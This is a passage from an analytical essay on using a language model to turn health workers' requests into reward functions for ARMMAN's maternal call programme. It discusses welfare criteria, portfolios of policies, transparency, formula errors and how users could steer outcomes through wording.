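In the ARMMAN setting, a single policy reached at least 92.4% of the best welfare for every p, and two policies reached 98.2%. Disaster relief seems to involve sharper conflicts, since one policy reached only 70.6% and two reached 90.4%. But one policy can do better than 70.6% there, because the lighter version found one that reached 88.5% by starting from a different p. Most of the benefit seems to come from optimising for some value of p at all. Policies optimised for two random values of p did nearly as well as the main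 algorithm's in both settings, while two random policies did far worse.

These are fractions of total welfare, so they can be high even when a policy misses most of the possible improvement over the default. Suppose each score is a ratio to the default policy and the best policy has a p-mean of 1.10. A policy at 92.4% of that has a p-mean of 1.016, barely above the default, which would itself reach 91%. Random policies in the ARMMAN pool averaged only 0.479, so a high fraction was not guaranteed there, but a planner should also check how the default scores on the same measure.

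### Similar welfare, different women

A portfolio can make the choice of p look unimportant even when the choice of policy matters. Under the utilitarian criterion, B has 98% of A's welfare, but A leaves older women worse off than the default policy, while B leaves them better off. Kim and colleagues plot a portfolio of three policies for ARMMAN's programme that affect the age bands and education levels quite differently. They present this variety as an advantage, because it gives staff real alternatives. It also means that staff can infer little about who gets the calls from a welfare figure close to the best.

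A portfolio can omit a candidate that has the same welfare as one it includes. Every p-mean weights the clauses equally, so swapping a candidate's two scores leaves its welfare unchanged. In the earlier pool of P (2.00, 1.00), Q (1.00, 2.00) and M (1.45, 1.45), a portfolio with α = 0.98 contains M and either P or Q, depending on how the program breaks the tie. A planner might see the option that doubles the utility of low-income women and never learn that another option in the pool does the same for older women.

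Importance weights would distinguish P from Q, but covering every set of weights takes many more policies. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) gives a bound for this case that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and shows that such growth is unavoidable in general. For a family of criteria that runs from the total to the worst-off, as the p-means do, the portfolio size in the paper's setting grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. Small portfolios are possible partly because they do not specify which group should come first.

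### Learning the criterion from past decisions

Another approach is to infer p from a planner's past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the planner has been maximising some weighted p-mean, perhaps without stating it, and ask how much data is needed to infer it. In one version, the data consist of each affected person's utility from each option and the planner's own welfare figure for that option. In the other, more realistic version, the planner only says which of two options is better.

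The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people, d, when the weights are known, and roughly in proportion to d log d when the method must learn the weights too. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons, which is four times as many when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

For an adjudicator, the clauses take the place of the people, so d is only two or three, but each comparison then has to be informative. If the clauses count equally, choosing B from A, B and C shows only that p lies between −57 and 0.39. A choice between (1.50, 1.05) and (1.20, 1.15) would reveal more, because the first pair of scores wins when p is above about −4.7 and the second wins below that. A few such questions could narrow p down.

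A planner's choice of A over B may not reveal her criterion, because the choice also depends on how she weights the clauses. She may be a utilitarian who counts both clauses equally, or she may prefer the Nash criterion and give the low-income clause 53% of the weight instead of 50%. Only further choices could show which explanation is right. The answer would matter for the next request, in which the clauses might concern different groups.

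Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued each possible recipient of a donation, but Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the decisions from a p-mean with known settings. Predictions improved with more data and less noise. Estimates of p varied more when the true p was negative, probably because changes in p make less difference in that range. An imprecise estimate of a negative p may do little harm in one pool but could change the winner in another.

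The experiment shows that the method can recover a planner's p-mean if she has one, but a real planner may not. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies planners whose dislike of inequality changes with the general level of welfare. Such a planner might accept inequality when everyone is badly off but insist on more equal outcomes when everyone is doing well. No p-mean fits her choices, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change a p-mean's ranking of the options.

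A criterion learned from past decisions would also reproduce their faults. If health workers had tended to overlook one group, the method could infer a low weight for that group and apply it to future decisions.

### Showing the frontier, showing a portfolio or fixing a rule

For a request with two clauses, it may be simplest to show the planner the frontier, meaning every candidate that isn't dominated. Kim and colleagues object that the frontier is usually large and gives no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs. Its size is a serious problem with many objectives or a continuous range of policies, but less so with 20 formulas. If scores on the clauses were independent, the frontier for 20 formulas would contain on average between three and four candidates with two clauses, and about seven with three. Conflict between the clauses would raise these numbers, but with two clauses the candidates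 would still fit on one plot, including both P and Q.

A portfolio becomes more useful as the number of clauses grows or the pool reaches the hundreds. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) studied how many solutions a portfolio needs for scheduling, routing and similar problems. Gupta and colleagues apply portfolios to pharmacy placement and argue that planners can then discuss where the pharmacies should go instead of debating p. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also train a set of fair policies, because a policy trained for one user's fixed preferences doesn't carry over to users with different ones.

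With either display, a person still makes the final choice and can favour a group without giving a reason. Fixing the criterion before the language model writes any formulas prevents this and treats similar requests alike. But a planner may commit to a criterion and then dislike the result. For example, someone who chose the utilitarian criterion because it sounded fair might be dismayed when it selects A. An organisation could reduce this risk by trying several criteria on pools from old requests, choosing the one whose selections it can defend, and keeping it for new requests. The choices staff made among the old candidates would also be the kind of data that Pardeshi and colleagues' method needs.

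### Who should choose

Verma and colleagues leave the choice of welfare function to the user, whom they expect to be a frontline health worker. These workers know the women and can tell when a priority is urgent. But if each worker can choose the criterion for each request, two women in the same circumstances may have different chances of getting a call because their health workers prefer different criteria. A health worker can also try all three criteria and keep the one that selects the reward function she already wanted.

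*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends that, in public policy, society specify the welfare function and researchers specify which states of the world are possible. In a calling programme, the organisation could set the criterion and the technical staff could build the simulator. This division of labour is harder to maintain in practice because whoever writes a yardstick or sets the zero point also affects which group benefits, so the organisation would have to approve those choices as well.

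Neither arrangement gives the mothers a say. Researchers have begun to survey the public about such criteria, though as applied to people's well-being rather than to clauses. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a scale from 0 to 10. With a move from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer was 72 for a move from 5 to 6 and 49 for a move from 9 to 10. The p-mean that best fits the median answers has a p of about 0.52.

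That figure depends on how the researchers fit the data and whom they ask. Fitting the mean instead of the median gives a p of about 0.38, which selects B among A, B and C, whereas the earlier value selects A. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and as a group they showed no aversion to inequality. Happier and older people were less averse to inequality, and people with higher incomes were more averse.

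It depends even more on how they ask. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a survey by Cooper and colleagues, in which 300 British adults judged gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 13 in that survey, but more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's results. The gamble figures would correspond to a p between roughly −0.8 and −2.3. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that, in gambles of this kind, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Harsanyi's argument from equal chances treats these two aversions as the same, so most of these participants were not reasoning as he recommends.

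Even a reliable survey wouldn't supply a p for the adjudicator, because the survey concerns how well off people are, while the clause scores measure how much groups have gained. In the earlier example, low-income women start at 5 good weeks out of 12 and older women at 9. A p of 0.52 selects A when applied to the clause scores, but B when applied to each group's average weeks (8.0 and 8.55 under A, 6.5 and 10.8 under B).

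Mothers in ARMMAN's programme would probably find abstract questions about p at least as hard as British adults did. It would be easier for them to compare two concrete outcomes, such as the average weeks of listening in each group under A and under B. But a low-income mother would have reason to favour A and an older mother to favour C, so their answers might only reflect which group had more members in the sample. The organisation could ask before any formulas exist, and describe each group only by how well off it is at the start, without naming it.

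## Whether adjudication makes prioritisation transparent and controllable

Verma and colleagues describe the adjudicator as transparent and configurable. Their argument has four premises:

1. The objectives are explicit, because the system treats each clause of the request separately.
2. The rule is explicit, because the user picks the social welfare function.
3. Anyone can inspect how each candidate scores on each clause.
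4. Changing the rule changes the outcome in the expected direction.

"Transparent" could mean that people can see the rule, that they can check the information it uses, or that they can foresee what it will select. The premises support the claim of transparency much more strongly in some of these senses than in others.

### What the adjudicator makes visible

The rule is easy to see. A health worker who picks the egalitarian criterion knows that the formula with the highest minimum score will win, and she can confirm this from the table of scores. The published description omits how the adjudicator breaks ties and treats negative gains, but a few lines of documentation would fix this.

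This improves on DLM, which Behari and colleagues also call transparent because it writes reward functions as readable code and shows how the good states are spread over each group. A DLM user can see what the chosen formula does, but not why the model chose it. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, the language model writes a complete reward function from the request, so the user has no table of rejected candidates to compare it with.

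The table lists each objective on a separate line, but only as a phrase. "Prioritise older mothers", for example, doesn't give an age. The scores are visible too, but checking them takes more work. To confirm that a formula scores 20 for older mothers, someone has to read the yardstick and rerun the simulation. When a language model has rated the formulas from 1 to 5, there is no calculation to repeat, and a sceptic can only ask the model to rate them again.

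The premise about direction holds for the scores by definition. In a fixed pool, switching from the utilitarian to the egalitarian criterion can never lower the minimum score or raise the sum, though it may leave the winner unchanged. The premise holds less reliably for the women themselves. In the tests based on ARMMAN's programme, the switch didn't raise the measured minimum when only the most extreme bands of each feature counted.

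Foreseeing the result is hardest, because the user knows what the rule favours but not which formulas the pool will contain. If every formula in the pool harms older mothers, even the egalitarian criterion will select one that does. The language model also writes new formulas each time, so the same request under the same rule could produce a different call list the next day. Verma and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

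### Choices made before the rule applies

By the time the adjudicator compares the scores, several other choices have already limited what it can select.

| Choice | Who or what makes it | What a person would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| How the request splits into clauses | The researchers, in the tests | The list of clauses |
| What "older" or "low" covers | The language model, in each formula | The bands that each formula uses |
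| Which formulas enter the pool | The language model | All 20 formulas and the prompts |
| Which formula guides the next round | The language model | Its pick in each round |
| What counts as success on a clause | The language model, through the yardstick | The code of the yardstick |

Who gets priority can depend on how a single word is read. Verma and colleagues print a request to focus on young mothers "and also focus on those with low education". Both formulas printed for it reward only women who are aged 30 or under and have no schooling beyond the fifth grade. One joins the two conditions with "and", while the other multiplies them, so they are equivalent and produce identical totals in the simulation. Neither gives any reward for a young mother with a degree, although "also" suggests two separate groups. If the rest of the pool shared this reading, no criterion could select a formula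 that gave her priority.

The model may also include groups that nobody asked for. When Behari and colleagues requested a slight preference for older women, on average only 54% of the features in the full loop's formulas also appeared in their target formula.

The model's pick in each round influences what it writes next, and the printed selection prompts suggest that these picks need checking. In one prompt, the stated goal is to favour agents with a low value of feature A, but the final question is which function is best for people with high education, a feature missing from the simulation. In another, the goal refers to high education and the final question to low education. The model picks the second of two formulas in all five printed examples, even in the two where both formulas produce the same totals.

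The mixed goals may be printing errors, and five examples are too few to establish a bias towards the second option. But if the real prompts contained such faults, the final table of scores wouldn't reveal them, because it shows only the formulas the model then wrote.

### A request for young mothers that rewarded schooling

The model answered a request about young mothers with a formula based on feature 7, which the prompt lists as schooling to between the sixth and ninth grade. This is the clearest printed example of an error made before the final selection.

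The list itself could be at fault. The prompt describes an array of 43 features but lists only 19. If the full array began with seven other features, number 7 would be ages 10 to 20 and the formula would be right. However, the same prompt includes a worked example for "older and rich" that uses features 4 and 18, which match the printed list. In another printed run, a formula based on feature 10, listed as graduates, raised utility among graduates by 39% and in most other groups by around 10%. The printed numbering was therefore probably the one in use, at least in that run. The answer about young mothers may be a genuine mistake or a leftover from an earlier version. (The prompt for the synthetic domain seems to have a leftover of its own, because it lists 15 features, numbered 0 to 14, but its worked examples use numbers 17, 18 and 19.)

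Readable code exposes this kind of error only to a reader who looks up what feature 7 is, which a busy health worker might not do. Printing feature names instead of numbers would help, since even someone who has never written a program would see that "state × schooling to grades 6–9" is wrong for a request about age.

The welfare function does not protect against errors in how gains are measured. Suppose the request is to prioritise young mothers and low-income mothers, and the pool contains two formulas with these invented gains.

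| Formula | Young mothers | Mothers with schooling to grades 6–9 | Low-income mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age formula | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Schooling formula | 1% | 18% | 12% |

With a correct yardstick for young mothers, the age formula scores 20 and 10 on the two clauses, and the schooling formula scores 1 and 12. The age formula wins under all three criteria, so the adjudicator correctly rejects the schooling formula. If the yardstick measures schooling instead, the age formula scores 2 and 10, and the schooling formula scores 18 and 12. The schooling formula then appears better on both clauses, so it wins under all three criteria and with any positive weights. A reader cannot tell from the scores that the yardstick for young mothers measures schooling.

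### How far the user can steer

Even with accurate scores, a user can only choose among the roughly 20 formulas in the pool, and some may work the same way. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dashboard for health workers, reports that formulas often looked different but gave the same reward for a large proportion of the women. Changing the criterion may therefore give a user only two or three distinct outcomes, and sometimes only one.

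Xiong and Tambe list SCLM, which Tambe co-authored, as offering no control over trade-offs. This is unfair, because users of SCLM can pick the welfare function and weight the clauses. Xiong and Tambe have a better point when they say that setting weights is a burden for people who express their preferences in words.

Verma and colleagues make a similar case in a version of their paper for security researchers. ARMOR, a system for allocating security resources at Los Angeles airport, originally had a graphical interface for adjusting the value of different outcomes. They call this interface rudimentary and suggest that staff could instead ask in words for "slightly more air marshals" on certain routes. Words are easier to supply than numbers, but two people who both write "slightly" may mean different amounts, and a language model may choose a third amount. With either kind of control, users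 would need to see the resulting allocation before accepting it.

Users can also tilt the result through wording. They can repeat a clause in different words, which adds to its weight in a sum, or change how the group is defined. Suppose a health worker wants more help for older mothers. A request for low-income and older mothers produces an income-leaning formula, with gains of 16% for low-income mothers and 10% for older mothers, and an age-leaning formula, with gains of 9% and 15%. She could ask for mothers over 50 instead of over 40, because a narrower group's percentages tend to vary more, or she could describe the group more broadly so that its percentages shrink.

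| Wording of the older clause | Scores, income-leaning | Scores, age-leaning | Sum selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16, 10 | 9, 15 | Income-leaning | Income-leaning |
| Narrower, doubling its scores | 16, 20 | 9, 30 | Age-leaning | Income-leaning |
| Broader, halving its scores | 16, 5 | 9, 7.5 | Income-leaning | Age-leaning |

She gets her way under the utilitarian criterion by describing the group narrowly, and under the egalitarian criterion by describing it broadly, because a clause with low scores determines the minimum. The Nash product selects the income-leaning formula in all three rows, which counts in favour of the Nash criterion where people have reasons to choose their words strategically. But new wording would rarely change every score on a clause in the same proportion, so the criterion wouldn't fully protect against this.

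Users who get the formula they wanted may still be surprised by who gets a call, because a woman's place on the list also depends on how much a call would help her and on how everyone else ranks that week. A rule whose result is completely predictable from a table of scores can therefore affect individual women in ways nobody expected.

### What a health worker sees in PRIORITY2REWARD

The dashboard in *PRIORITY2REWARD* is a partial solution because it shows the simulated effects of a request. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated it at the AAAI conference in 2025, using ARMMAN's data and a simulated programme of the same size as in SCLM's tests.

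The health worker types a priority into a text box on the dashboard. Gemini Pro then writes four reward functions, and the system simulates the calls ten times under each. The list of proposed functions updates while the system is still working. For each function, the worker can open two sets of interactive charts, one showing how calls are divided among groups of women and the other showing how engagement is divided. Both include the default policy for comparison, and the worker can click through for more detail.

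Both sets of charts are useful. A group might get many more calls but hardly any more good weeks, and a chart of engagement alone wouldn't show that the programme was using its budget there to little effect. The comparison with the default also shows losses in groups that the request didn't mention. However, the engagement charts are only as accurate as the simulation, and SCLM's tests relied on invented call effects.

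Verma, Nguyen and colleagues say that DLM's original planner couldn't handle more than a few hundred women in practice. To make the tool fast enough for everyday use, they replaced the planner with the Whittle index and stored indices the system had already computed. Together these changes made the tool about five times faster.

The dashboard runs on DLM and has no adjudicator, so the language model still chooses the function that best fits the request. The worker sees no scores for each clause and can't choose a criterion. She can foresee the effects of a formula better than a user of SCLM as published, but has less information about why the system recommends it. The two systems would combine well, and a single screen could show the table of scores, the winner under each criterion, and the charts for each winner.

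Verma, Nguyen and colleagues say that their tool lets health workers take part in decisions and helps to decentralise planning. Their demonstration is simulated and they report no study with health workers, so these claims are hopes rather than findings. SCLM has no user study either, and according to its paper, ARMMAN hasn't deployed it.

### Remedies that keep the adjudicator

Better tools and records could answer many of these criticisms. A larger pool of formulas would give users more choice. At the speed of Verma and colleagues' experiments, about 30 seconds per formula, 200 formulas would take 100 minutes. But if the model misinterprets "and also" to mean only women in both groups, all 200 formulas could repeat the mistake. Varying the prompt would probably help more, for example by asking for some formulas that reward women in either group and some that reward only women in both.

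Keeping logs would take less work. For each request, the system could save the clauses, prompts, formulas, yardsticks, scores, criterion and winner. The log would show whether the schooling formula was a misprint, and ARMMAN could consult it if a mother asked why others were getting calls. It would help only if somebody read it, so ARMMAN would have to assign someone to review at least a sample of requests.

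Plots of the frontier and importance weights would help users compare formulas, but both depend on the scores. With the faulty yardstick in the example above, the schooling formula would be above and to the right of the age formula on the plot, so it would look better for both groups.

Auditing the clauses would deal with that problem more directly. Before writing any formulas, the system could show the health worker how it has interpreted her request, for example "older: aged 41 and over, 190 women", and ask her to confirm or correct it. The language model would then not need to write yardsticks for groups based on recorded features. Once the worker has ticked the right age bands, the yardstick is s for women in those bands and 0 for everyone else. All the priority clauses in Verma and colleagues' tests concerned such groups.

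The model's judgement would matter more for vaguer requests, such as favouring women who find technology difficult, because the records have no feature that measures this. Behari and colleagues found that simulated outcomes may not give the model enough information to improve its formulas for such requests, and suggested that people may have to give feedback.

An audit could also rephrase the clauses, reverse their order, or translate the request, and check whether the winner changes. Behari and colleagues tested only English requests and say tests in Indian languages are necessary. A health worker who writes in Marathi might get a different formula from a colleague who asks for the same thing in English.

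### Requests from several users

Verma and colleagues write that SCLM "can easily be extended" to requests from several users. Putting everyone's clauses in one table is easy, but the clauses would then come from several health workers, each with her own interests, rather than from one person. Each may want more calls for the women she works with, and can word her request accordingly.

SCLM's one safeguard against this is that users supply requests and the system works out the scores. A worker can't give her favourite formula a 5 and all the others a 1, as she could if workers rated the formulas themselves. She could still split her request into more clauses or redraw a group, as in the example above. To do this well, she would have to guess what the pool will contain and what her colleagues will ask for, which is hard for a single request but easier with weekly use.

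No design can remove such incentives completely without making other sacrifices. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any procedure with no element of chance and at least three possible outcomes either lets one participant dictate the outcome or sometimes leaves a participant without a move that is best whatever the others do. A practical system can therefore only make manipulation difficult or unrewarding.

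A simple remedy is for the adjudicator to average the clause scores within each request before combining the requests. Suppose one worker's request has three clauses and another's has one. The first formula scores 5 on each of the first worker's clauses and 2 on the second worker's, for a sum of 17. The second formula scores 2 on each of the first worker's clauses and 8 on the second worker's, for a sum of 14. If the adjudicator averages within each request first, the totals become 7 and 10, and the second formula wins. Averaging removes the advantage of listing more clauses, but it gives each worker equal weight, which may be hard to justify if one looks after 1,000 women and the other 100.

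A single formula may also neglect the minority. Blair et al. (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that combining many people's feedback into one reward model may suppress minority preferences, and propose a separate reward model for each person. Similarly, a calling programme with seven health workers and 210 weekly calls could give each worker 30 calls and her own formula. Nobody could then take calls from a colleague through clever wording, but the programme could no longer move calls to wherever they help most.

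### Testing whether users understand and can steer the system

Researchers have tested related systems with people. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Vossler et al., 2023) tested a method for learning people's priorities that had done well in simulation. It used an online marketplace for paid tasks, with questions about which COVID-19 patients to prioritise. Blair et al. ran studies with 30 participants, in which a language model guided them through a reflective dialogue about an artificial agent's behaviour. A second model then used the dialogue to judge new behaviour, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version without it.

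A study of SCLM would need participants like its intended users, health workers writing in their own languages. It could randomly assign them to one of two versions of the dashboard. Both would show the same pool and charts, but one would recommend the language model's pick, while the other would show the scores for each clause and let the worker set the criterion.

Three tasks would match the three meanings of transparency and also test control.

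- To test whether workers understand the rule, researchers could show them a table of scores and ask which formula would win under each criterion.
- To test whether they can check the inputs, researchers could plant errors in half of the yardsticks, such as schooling in place of age, and count how many the workers find and how many correct yardsticks they reject.
- To test whether they can foresee and steer the result, researchers could ask each worker beforehand which of several concrete outcomes she would prefer, described as average good weeks for each group. They could then measure how close her final selection comes to that outcome, how many attempts she needs, and what happens to the groups she didn't mention.

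A fairly small study could detect a substantial difference. If 30% of workers noticed a planted error with one version and 60% with the other, about 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

The steering task should repeat the same request with a newly written pool of reward functions, because a worker who reaches her preferred outcome once may have been lucky with the functions on offer. If she reaches it again from a different pool, and does so more often than workers who see only the model's pick, the criterion gives her usable control. If she does no better than they do, the table of scores may still be worth keeping for auditors, but it would be hard to claim that it lets health workers decide who gets a call.
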